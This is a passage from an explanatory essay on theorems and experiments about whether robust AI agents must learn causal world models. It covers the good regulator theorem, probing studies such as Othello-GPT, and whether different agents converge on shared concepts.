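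The agent may still work out which shift has occurred. A doctor might examine the new patients, conclude that somebody has cleared their infections, and rely on existing knowledge of what follows. The theorem covers such an agent too, provided its regret stays low. In practice, identifying the shift can be hard to distinguish from learning on the spot. If an AI system receives the records of 50 earlier patients from the new ward, it could use them to identify the shift or to see which treatment worked. An experimenter could test this by removing the treatment results from the records and checking whether the system's choices got worse.

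The 2025 theorem about many goals largely avoids the problem. The robot has to press the red or green button before it pushes the door, so its first choice can't depend on what happens in the ten pushes. It must have the relevant information by the time it receives the goal.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older than these theorems. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove it, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. They considered a system in some state S, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on S and R. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

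The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always taking the action whose outcome was already more common overall. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states, where a regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets one outcome five sixths of the time and another one sixth of the time. The entropy is 0.65 bits, and it would fall to zero if the regulator always chose the more common outcome instead of tossing the coin. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby dismissed this random choice as unnecessary complexity. They concluded that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same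 state, and called such a regulator a model of the system.

By this standard, a sailor who stays in port every day is a model of the weather. The outcome is always a day in port, so its entropy is zero, and the sailor responds consistently to each kind of weather, even though the response is the same for all of them. Low entropy isn't a sign of success either, since a thermostat that reliably kept a room at 350°F would count as an excellent regulator. The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly, which leaves it little need for a model.

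Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repairs the result by making the regulator store information for a later decision. Suppose the sailor reads the instruments in the evening, writes a note and forgets the readings. In the morning, the sailor learns how much a day in port is worth, which changes from day to day, and must decide using only that value and the note. Sailing is worth 0.3 if the chance of a storm is 70%, and 0.1 if it is 90%. If a day in port were always worth 0.4, the sailor should stay there in either case, so the note could just say "stay". But if a day in port might be worth only 0.2, the note has to distinguish between the two chances, because at that value the sailor should go to sea at 70% and stay at 90%.

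If a day in port can have any value from 0 to 1, the note must be different for any two different chances of a storm. If paper is also so expensive that the sailor writes down nothing unnecessary, the note will contain the chance of a storm, in some code, and nothing else. Wentworth proves more generally that what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the probability of each possible state of the system, given the earlier information. This requires that the regulator chooses optimally, that its information arrives in stages, that it stores as little as possible, and that the later information can present it with enough different problems.

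Wentworth's result is about what the agent has in memory, so unlike the 2024 and 2025 theorems, it supports the second of the three claims. But it assumes that storage is limited. Without that limit, a sailor could instead copy out all the readings and wait until morning to interpret them. The stored model also gives only the chance of a storm tomorrow, not what causes storms or what would happen if somebody jammed the needle.

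Richens and Everitt describe their theorem as "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem". Domain dependence rules out the case of the sailor who should always stay in port. The observer also recovers something recognisable as a model, with arrows and probabilities that someone could check against the environment.

### Beliefs that fit behaviour

Representation theorems also derive a model from an agent's choices. In the best-known example, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, the person behaves as if maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. Halpern and Piermont's theorem about preferences between interventions is another example.

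Representation theorems don't require the agent to be right about anything. Suppose a doctor from the second hospital moves to the first and still believes that inflammation causes infection. This doctor's choices are consistent, so a representation theorem would attribute the second hospital's causal model to the doctor. But on some of the mixed wards, those choices would lose about 0.13 per patient. If the permitted regret was 0.06, the doctor wouldn't count as robust, and Richens and Everitt's theorem wouldn't apply. Because regret measures the agent's choices against what actually works, their theorem can show that the recovered model is approximately true.

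Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses at random. We can find beliefs and utilities that fit its behaviour, such as indifference between all outcomes, but the agent didn't need to learn anything about its environment to behave that way.

They also adapt their theorem to an agent with false beliefs. They assume that the agent nearly always does as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same algorithm then recovers that model within the same error bound. This assumption is weaker than Savage's in some ways, because the agent can plan imperfectly and only has to reveal its favourite option, not a complete ranking. But it presupposes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to argue that agents need one.

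### Intelligence without representation

The case against internal models comes mainly from Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), which argues that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a door doesn't need to remember whether it is open, and what it sees can't be out of date. Accurate models of real environments are also extremely hard to learn, and their mistakes limit the agents that plan with them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that later developments have largely supported Brooks, since engineers have built agents that handle many different tasks without giving them an explicit model.

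Much of this is consistent with the theorems. A robust agent doesn't need explicit representations, as the doctor with the memorised gains shows. Agents may also need much less information if they see everything relevant, can experiment safely or have only immediate goals.

But an agent can't observe what hasn't happened yet, such as how often the sticky door will open in the next ten pushes. To choose well for enough goals that depend on such outcomes, it must have information, in some form, about how the door behaves.

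Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true if a model-free agent is one that lacks the information. But engineers usually call an agent model-free if they trained it without building or learning an explicit model. The theorem doesn't rule out success with such training, but it implies that a successful agent will have acquired the information anyway. The theorem also implies that if nobody can learn how some environment works from the available data, no training method can guarantee an agent that succeeds at long tasks there. That conclusion requires only the first of the three claims.

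Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to reconcile the two sides. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment and updating them with new information. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and the heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 23. Whenever the heater is on, an observer can attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room is between 19 and 23 degrees. The attributed beliefs stay true as long as the system started in a suitable state.

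The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, and Virgo and colleagues agree that there is little point in taking that attribution seriously. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue and determine where to look next. Most agents fall between the two, and Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure an agent's place in that range.

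## Checking the claim against trained systems

Applying the 2024 theorem to a real AI system involves testing separately whether the system keeps choosing well when somebody changes its environment and whether it has a causal model inside. The doctor with the rule book would pass the first test, even though the book contains no causal arrows. A doctor who understands both conditions perfectly but can't do arithmetic would fail the first test despite having a causal model.

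To test for robustness, a researcher needs a list of the environment's variables and a simulator in which to intervene on each of them. The researcher freezes the system so that it can't retrain, tells it about a shift, records its decisions and calculates how much expected utility they lose compared with the best policy. One large loss shows that the system isn't robust. Robustness is harder to establish, because the bound has to hold for infinitely many mixtures of interventions. If the system does well under 300 shifts chosen at random, the researcher can be about 95% confident that it would do badly under at most 1% of all such shifts. But that 1% might include every shift that depends on a particular arrow.

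If a system fails, the theorem has no implications for what it has learned, and the researcher has to look inside.

### Reading a network's state and changing it

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations on inputs for which they know the state of the environment, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that state from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the state.

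The network might not use this information, so the researchers also change the activations until the probe indicates a different state, then check whether the network's output changes. This is a bit like secretly altering today's air pressure entry in the sailor's notebook and watching whether the sailor still puts to sea.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used this method on Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares, and never gave it a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was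 illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They also trained a version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

A probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The comparison matters because the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from the moves. Richens and colleagues point out that it can be unclear whether a model that researchers recover this way is in the agent, the probe or both.

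Li and colleagues then changed the activations so that the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered boards, and its predictions after the change averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

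This is strong evidence that the network calculates legal moves from something like a board. Richens and Everitt say the representation works "much like a causal model". But a board position is only a state. Richens and colleagues reserve "world model" for something that predicts how states change, and the experiment tested only the step from the current board to the legal moves.

Later studies have mostly strengthened the finding. When Li and colleagues tried to read the board with a linear probe, the simplest kind, it made errors on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works if it is trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. The network already encoded the board, but in different variables from those the first researchers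 had used. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled boards.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network can predict the next step very well while having learned almost nothing about the system behind those steps. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, where play continues until the board is full. A player who picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

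In their main experiment, they turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions across 4,580 intersections and trained networks to predict the next turn. Some networks were trained only on efficient routes, and another on random walks. Two of the tests checked whether a network's predictions fit the street map. The first tested whether it allowed the same continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The second used routes that led to different intersections, and tested whether the network could pick out the continuations possible from only one of them. They also replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

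| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats the same place alike (perfect score 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tells different places apart (perfect score 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
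| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

The first network found the true shortest route between 97% of new pairs of intersections, but its accuracy dropped sharply after a few wrong turns. Even the network trained on random walks had no coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw one from its routes, they had to include streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They also added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain why the network's map was incoherent.

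These results don't contradict the theorems. A counterexample would be a system that stayed robust without the relevant information, and the network trained on shortest routes wasn't robust. The network trained on random walks is a harder case, because it coped with fairly frequent detours even though it often failed to recognise that two routes had reached the same place. But it too got worse when most of its turns were replaced. The detours also changed only the car's movements, not the streets, whereas the 2024 theorem requires the agent to handle changes to the environment.

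The first network had learned to find a route from a given origin, so restarting it after each detour, with the current intersection as the new origin, would probably prevent many of its failures. But something would have to keep track of the car's location, which would require a map.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games did well on their tests and played almost perfectly whatever moves they forced on it. The other, trained on about 112,000 mostly sensible games between human players, failed as soon as they forced moves on it.

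### Ellipses and forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a different test on a network that predicted the orbits of planets. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, and it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact). They then gave it a little extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already used Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples to learn this.

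The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predictions, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

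They also retested networks trained on Othello by teaching them new facts about the board. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same legal moves. The transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.62 for telling boards apart (1 is best), compared with 0.84 for one that had never seen the game. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because a network may calculate legal moves from a board and still rely on those moves when it learns something new.

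*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to how its designers had set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

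The result then depended on how many past positions the network received. With 100, its activations encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network that received 100 positions, which encoded Kepler's ellipse better than Newton's force, also made better predictions.

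So two networks can learn different models from the same orbits, and the one that predicts better need not have learned the better physics. The difference should matter if a passing star nudges the planet. The Newtonian network would need only two positions recorded after the nudge to predict the new orbit, whereas the Keplerian network would be fitting a single ellipse to positions from two different ones. Liu and colleagues speculate that adapting to radically new situations requires knowing the mechanism. Every orbit in their main experiment had a sun of the same mass, so the experiment couldn't show whether either network could predict the effect of a heavier sun.

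### What an explicit graph adds

If robust agents need causal information, giving them a causal graph might help. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell tested this in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (July 2026), using simulated agents that had to open doors in order, avoid collisions or pass each other in a narrow corridor. They trained networks on recordings of expert agents to predict these environments.

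A network trained on recordings of experts can learn the experts' habits as if they were physical laws. In traffic, for example, it might represent one car moving off as the cause of the car beside it doing the same, when a green light has set both in motion. Ghosh and colleagues broke up these habits by making each agent act at random some of the time. They then used a standard method to extract a causal graph from the recordings, and gave some networks the graph as a set of weights on their inputs.

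As the share of random actions rose, the graphs became more accurate and the networks' predictions for unfamiliar behaviour improved, in one environment by up to a factor of 100. The randomness caused both improvements. Across 1,240 trained models, more accurate graphs went with better predictions overall, but not among models with the same share of random actions. When the networks could observe everything, those without a graph did just as well as those with one.

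The graph did help when information was missing, or when the researchers changed the environment's layout, for example by stretching a room. A corrupted graph was worse than none. These results concern only one way of using a graph, and Ghosh and colleagues mostly measured prediction error, not regret.

Ding, Lai and colleagues reported larger benefits from a built-in causal module in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026). In a simulation of three bodies attracting each other, they changed the current state and asked each system to pick out the correct next state from a set of candidates. Adding the module roughly doubled the average success rate of eight systems, and raised one system's from 11% to 41%. But the module could also learn from the simulator's true state during training, so the graph may not account for all of the improvement.

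The theorems are compatible with either result because they require the information, not a separate graph. Random walks, random Othello games and random actions all seem to have helped because they exposed the networks to the consequences of unusual choices. This can take a lot of data when there are several agents. By Ghosh and colleagues' bound, four agents that each act at random half the time need about 16 times as much data as fully random ones, and about 10,000 times as much if each acts at random a tenth of the time.

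### Frontier models in unfamiliar environments

Frontier models are much more capable than these networks, but it is harder to check what they have learned because nobody can write down the true causal model of everything they deal with. One approach is to test whether a model uses a simulator when given one. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks included pushing boxes around a warehouse and crossing a frozen lake without falling in. Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did slightly worse on average when they had access to it. Models in the GPT-5 family were the exception.

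The agents had an accurate transition model available but mostly failed to benefit from it, which illustrates that having a model is different from using it. But the newest language model in the study was GPT-5, which was well behind the best models by late 2026.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark better shows how fast AI systems have improved. It places an agent in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the games at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's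 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

These scores are strong evidence that AI systems can do more than repeat patterns from familiar environments. An agent that solves a new game must have learned a lot about what its actions do. But it learns this by experimenting in that game, like the doctor who tries the painkiller on each new ward, so its score doesn't show that it had the causal knowledge beforehand. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the agent knows every cause in the game, since it may need to know only a few of them to win.

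A researcher could adapt the benchmark to test this. Once an agent has solved a game, the researcher would change one rule, tell the agent exactly what changed, and score only its first attempt. Repeating this for many rules, including some that affect the outcome only indirectly, would come much closer to the 2024 theorem's condition. The agent would still learn the original game by playing it, but it would have to work out the consequences of each change from what it already knew.

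### The risk of a circular argument

Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that using responses to internal changes as proof of a world model "risks circular reasoning". If researchers alter a network's internal representation of the board and assume the network will respond with good moves for the new board, they are assuming that it has low regret under interventions. The 2024 theorem shows that an agent with low regret under enough interventions already has a causal model, so the researchers have assumed most of what they wanted to prove.

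Li and colleagues measured the responses to their 2,000 altered boards instead of assuming them, so the warning matters little for those cases. It matters more when someone generalises from them to every change researchers could make. The method also lets researchers blame a clumsy edit, rather than the lack of a world model, when a change doesn't have the expected effect. Li and colleagues tried starting their changes at different layers and reported the best results from the fourth. Researchers could avoid this problem by fixing the editing method in advance and counting every failure as evidence against a world model.

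Even then, the experiment would not be entirely independent of the test for robustness. Both check whether behaviour stays appropriate under intervention, but in the experiment the researchers alter the network's representation of the board instead of the board itself. Someone who argued that Othello-GPT has a causal model both because of Li and colleagues' result and because the theorem implies that robust systems have one would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

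## Deciding whether two robust agents share concepts

If two agents are robust in the strict sense, so that they always choose optimally, and the same variables are ancestors of both their utilities, then their policies must encode the same causal model. By Theorem 1, a strictly robust agent's policy determines the environment's actual graph and probabilities, and these are the same whoever is acting in it. This holds even if the agents want opposite things, learned the model differently, or are made of different materials. For example, an observer who questioned two such agents at the first hospital, a human doctor and a neural network, would find in both cases that infection raises the chance of inflammation from 0.25 to 0.75.

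This supports the second step of the argument for shared values, that robust agents in the same environment learn the same causal model. But it applies only if the agents make no mistakes, their utilities have the same ancestors, and the same list of variables describes the environment for both.

### What each agent cares about and can see

A doctor whose utility depends only on the treatment and the infection can choose the best treatment after every distributional shift without knowing that inflammation exists. A doctor who cares only about inflammation must know about both conditions to be equally robust, because infection causes inflammation.

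If both doctors must know about a variable, they must also know about its causes, because the causes of an ancestor are also ancestors. Both doctors therefore need to know how the contaminated well affects infection. Whatever two optimal agents must both know forms a causal model of its own, with no causes missing. The agents will tend to agree about the causes of the variables they share, but one of them may know nothing about the effects. If no variable affects both a doctor's utility and a sailor's, the theorem gives no reason to expect their models to overlap at all, even if they live in the same town.

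The concepts an agent needs also depend on what it can observe, because it must know about any variable it uses as a clue. Suppose two doctors want the same things but only one has a thermometer. That doctor must know how often an infection causes a fever, while the other can ignore fevers.

If two agents succeed at enough goals involving every part of the same environment, the 2025 theorem implies that they encode roughly the same transition model. They may still encode different causal links within a single time step.

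### Different mistakes hide different links

Two imperfect agents with equally low regret can reveal different parts of the same causal graph, and the parts may not overlap at all. Suppose a second doctor at the hospital prescribes an antibiotic instead of a painkiller, and the gains from treating are as follows:

| Patient has | Gain from painkiller | Gain from antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | −0.4 | −0.4 |
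| Inflammation only | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Infection only | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each doctor's regret may be as high as 0.06, and the observer happens to see every flip at its true point. The painkiller doctor's choices then show that infection affects inflammation, but not that the well affects infection.

The antibiotic doctor gives the opposite result. If the observer holds inflammation at Y = 1, they can infer from this doctor's choices that the chance of infection is between 23% and 37% for patients who haven't drunk from the well, and between 66% and 94% for those who have. The ranges don't overlap, so the observer draws an arrow from the well to infection. But inflammation changes the gain from the antibiotic by only 0.1, so the doctor's choices are consistent with any chance of inflammation from 0 to 1, whether or not the patient has an infection. The observer therefore draws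 no arrow between infection and inflammation.

Both graphs are correct but incomplete, and they have no arrow in common. Low regret therefore implies a shared model only if it is low enough for what both agents care about.

### One patient, two lists of variables

Richens and Everitt take the variable set as given, and their argument that a complete set always exists doesn't show that there is only one. They also leave out shifts that change which variables the environment contains.

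Suppose an observer describes patients using infection (X) and a new variable S, which is 1 if the patient has either infection or inflammation (Y) but not both, and 0 otherwise. X and S together contain the same information as X and Y. For example, a patient with X = 1 and S = 1 has an infection but no inflammation.

The observer now questions the original painkiller doctor about do(X = 0) and do(X = 1), and finds the same flips as before, at 12/17 and 1/2. But the probabilities the observer works out from those flips are for S instead of Y:

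| | Chance that Y = 1 | Chance that S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After do(X = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After do(X = 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Infection (X) changes the chance of inflammation (Y) but not the chance of a mismatch (S), and setting S doesn't change the chance of infection. So an observer who uses X and Y draws an arrow from X to Y, while one who uses X and S draws no arrow, even though the doctor, patients and hospital are the same.

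The two observers disagree about what counts as changing one variable and leaving the rest alone. To set S to 0 without changing X, someone must give inflammation to every infected patient and remove it from everyone else. That means setting Y by a rule that depends on X, so the intervention isn't local in terms of X and Y. Conversely, giving everyone inflammation is local in terms of X and Y but not in terms of X and S, because it makes S the opposite of X.

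The observers agree on all the facts, and each could use their full causal model to work out the right decisions for the other's shifts, but the agents they study might not be able to. The doctor with the rule book could have a correct entry for every mixture of local interventions on X and Y, but no entry for "make inflammation match infection". Whether an agent counts as robust therefore depends on the list of variables too, so we can't use robustness to decide which list is right.

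Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well. Frederick Eberhardt extended the result to linear models and asked whether simplicity, or the interventions that are actually possible, could favour one set over the other. James Woodward has proposed criteria for good variables, including that each one should be settable independently of the rest.

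Choosing the simplest description gives the wrong answer in the hospital example, where the description without an arrow is simpler but no doctor would use it. Choosing variables by which interventions are possible works better, since a drug can reduce inflammation whether or not the patient has an infection. But the same mathematics also fits a simple cipher, in which a sender combines a secret digit X with a message S to produce the transmitted digit Y. The natural variables are then X and S, because the sender chooses them separately. The better set of variables depends on what someone can change independently, so two agents that can change different things could have good reasons to use different variables.

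### Different levels of detail

Agents may also describe the same thing more or less finely. Researchers study this under the name of causal abstraction. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, give the examples of cells and organs, neurons and brain regions, and individuals and populations. An abstraction needs a map τ from detailed states to coarse ones, and a map ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones. It is exact if, for every intervention ι in a chosen set,

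$$\tau\big(P^{\text{detailed}}_{\iota}\big) = P^{\text{coarse}}_{\omega(\iota)}.$$

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as intervening directly in the coarse model. Any difference is the abstraction error.

Suppose the infection has two equally common strains. Strain A causes inflammation in 90% of patients and strain B in 60%, so the average is 75%. A doctor who recognises only "infection" has a model that puts the rate at 75%. If somebody infects the whole ward with strain A, that figure is 15 percentage points too low, and no other single figure would be right for both strains.

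The coarse model may still be good enough. If nobody can choose the strain, and strain A's share of infections stays between 40% and 60%, the true figure stays between 72% and 78%. Felekis and colleagues define abstractions that must hold over a limited range of conditions like this one. This is stricter than requiring them to hold under a single set of conditions, but easier to satisfy than requiring them to hold under all possible conditions. They note that perfect abstractions are rare in practice.

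A doctor who knows about both strains can translate their knowledge into the coarse doctor's terms, but the coarse doctor can't translate back. If the strain affects the patient's utility and the shifts include changes to the strain, the coarse doctor will sometimes choose badly and so won't be robust. The theorem therefore implies that robust agents must make fine distinctions, but only those that somebody has put on the list.

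### When two memories must match

*What Capable Agents Must Know* contains a corollary that comes closer to showing that two minds are alike, because it compares the agents' memories and not just their policies. The agents bet on the outcomes of tests, like the sailors who bet on storms. A bet is confident if its chance of winning is at least one half plus some fixed margin. For each history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far, we can list the confident bets that the tests call for. An agent makes no surplus distinctions if its memory is in the same state for any two histories with the same list. Suppose two agents face the same tests, have vanishing regret and make no surplus distinctions. Then each agent's memory is a relabelling of the other's.

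Suppose two sailors each read the instruments every evening, write a note, and later bet on the next day's weather using only their own note. The readings imply a storm chance of 90%, 80%, 20% or 10%, and the margin is 0.25. The right bet is "storm" at 90% or 80% and "calm" at 20% or 10%. One sailor writes "storm" or "calm", and the other draws a red or blue flag. Anyone who knows which color means "storm" can translate either sailor's notes into the other's.

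If a sailor makes no surplus distinctions, the right bets determine the note. If the sailor's regret vanishes, the note also determines the right bets, because a sailor who wrote the same note on a 90% evening and a 10% evening would bet badly after one of them. Each sailor's notes therefore correspond one-to-one with the right bets, and so with the other sailor's notes.

The match fails if the sailors face different tests. If the second sailor bets only on the height of the tide, the notes will be about tides and may contain no information about storms. Nayebi stresses that an agent's tasks determine which structure it needs, and that no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

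With the margin in this example, a sailor with an average regret of 2% could still write the same note for evenings that call for opposite confident bets in up to 6% of the cases a tester draws. Two sailors with equally low regret could therefore confuse different evenings.

The hardest condition for real agents to meet is that they make no surplus distinctions. If the second sailor also records the phase of the moon, we can work out the first sailor's notes from the second's, but not the reverse. If the first sailor then starts recording what was for dinner, neither set of notes determines the other, although both still contain all the right bets. An agent can succeed without forgetting irrelevant things. People remember many of them, and large neural networks have plenty of room to store them.

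The corollary also requires that whenever two histories have different lists of confident bets, their confident bets are opposite on at least one test. Suppose the chance of a storm is 60% on some evenings and 90% on others. The 60% evenings have no confident bet, so their list differs from that of the 90% evenings, but "storm" is the better bet on both. One sailor could write "storm" on all of these evenings, and another could write "perhaps storm" on the 60% ones. Both would bet perfectly, and neither would make a surplus distinction as Nayebi defines it, but their notes wouldn't match.

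Even when all the conditions hold, the corollary shows only that the two agents tell the same histories apart, not that they divide the world into the same variables. For example, a note that records infection and inflammation is a relabelling of one that records infection and mismatch.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those parts with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that the two are independent once we know the latent's value. This condition is called **mediation**.

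They prove that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies **redundancy**, which means that X₁ and X₂ are each enough to determine it on their own. A latent that meets both conditions is a **natural latent**. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. We could measure it in any reasonably large region of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives us almost no information about a distant one.

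To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This is allowed, because X₁ accounts for its own connection with X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, X₁ must determine it. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Redundancy is also sufficient, because any information that X₁ and X₂ each contain in full must also be in any latent that accounts for the connection between them.

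A natural latent can easily fail to exist, as in the harbour example. Let X₁ be the barometer needle and X₂ the weather. All four combinations of needle and weather occur, so the only variable that can be determined with certainty from either one alone is a constant, and a constant can't explain their correlation. One sailor could explain the correlation by air pressure and another could treat the needle's position as the basic fact, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee a translation between their concepts.

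Suppose instead that there are a thousand barometers on each side of the harbour. Each is right about whether the pressure is high or low 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority reading on either side is then almost certain to be right, so the pressure is very nearly a natural latent.

The theorem also covers cases like this one, where its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it a thousand times and records whether heads or tails came up more often. A second thousand flips will nearly always give the same result unless the coin is close to fair, and on average leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result, compared with 1 bit for the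 toss of a fair coin.

Natural latents partly address the problem of variable choice, because Alice doesn't need to know which latents Bob uses. But she and Bob must already agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. They must also have latents, which the doctor with the rule book doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that minds with limited capacity will often come to use natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that explain a connection, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof. The theorem also covers only prediction, so two agents could share a natural latent and still disagree about what would happen if somebody changed it.

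### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell point out that people manage to understand each other, and that a baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples. For AI systems, the best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learned from images and others from text.

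Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the usual measurements of similarity between networks were misleading. Networks with longer lists of activations can look similar by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to give networks with more layers higher scores. More capable networks tend to have both longer lists of activations and more layers. To correct for these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the texts no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

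Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 matched images and texts. One family of measures compares the overall geometry of two representations. The best-known of these had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction, and only 0.45 after it. Another measure compares only neighbours. For each item, it takes the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest texts in the language model, then counts how many items are on both lists. For unrelated models, the overlap would be about 1%. The correlation between this measure and capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction, but the distances between neighbours didn't match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close to which.

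In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. They add a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction, this overlap also generally increased with capability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the trend became weaker for both trees and neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on distances.

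The tree is not fully independent of the neighbour measure, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. More than half of its links therefore join nearest neighbours, so agreement about neighbours could account for much of the agreement about trees.

Agreement about neighbours is still relevant to the choice of variables. Suppose we call two patients similar if they differ in only one variable. In terms of infection and inflammation, a healthy patient is similar to one who has only an infection. In terms of infection and mismatch, those two patients differ in both variables, while the healthy patient is similar to one with both infection and inflammation. Networks that used completely different variables would probably disagree about neighbours in the same way, so the growing agreement between networks is some evidence that their variables are not completely different.

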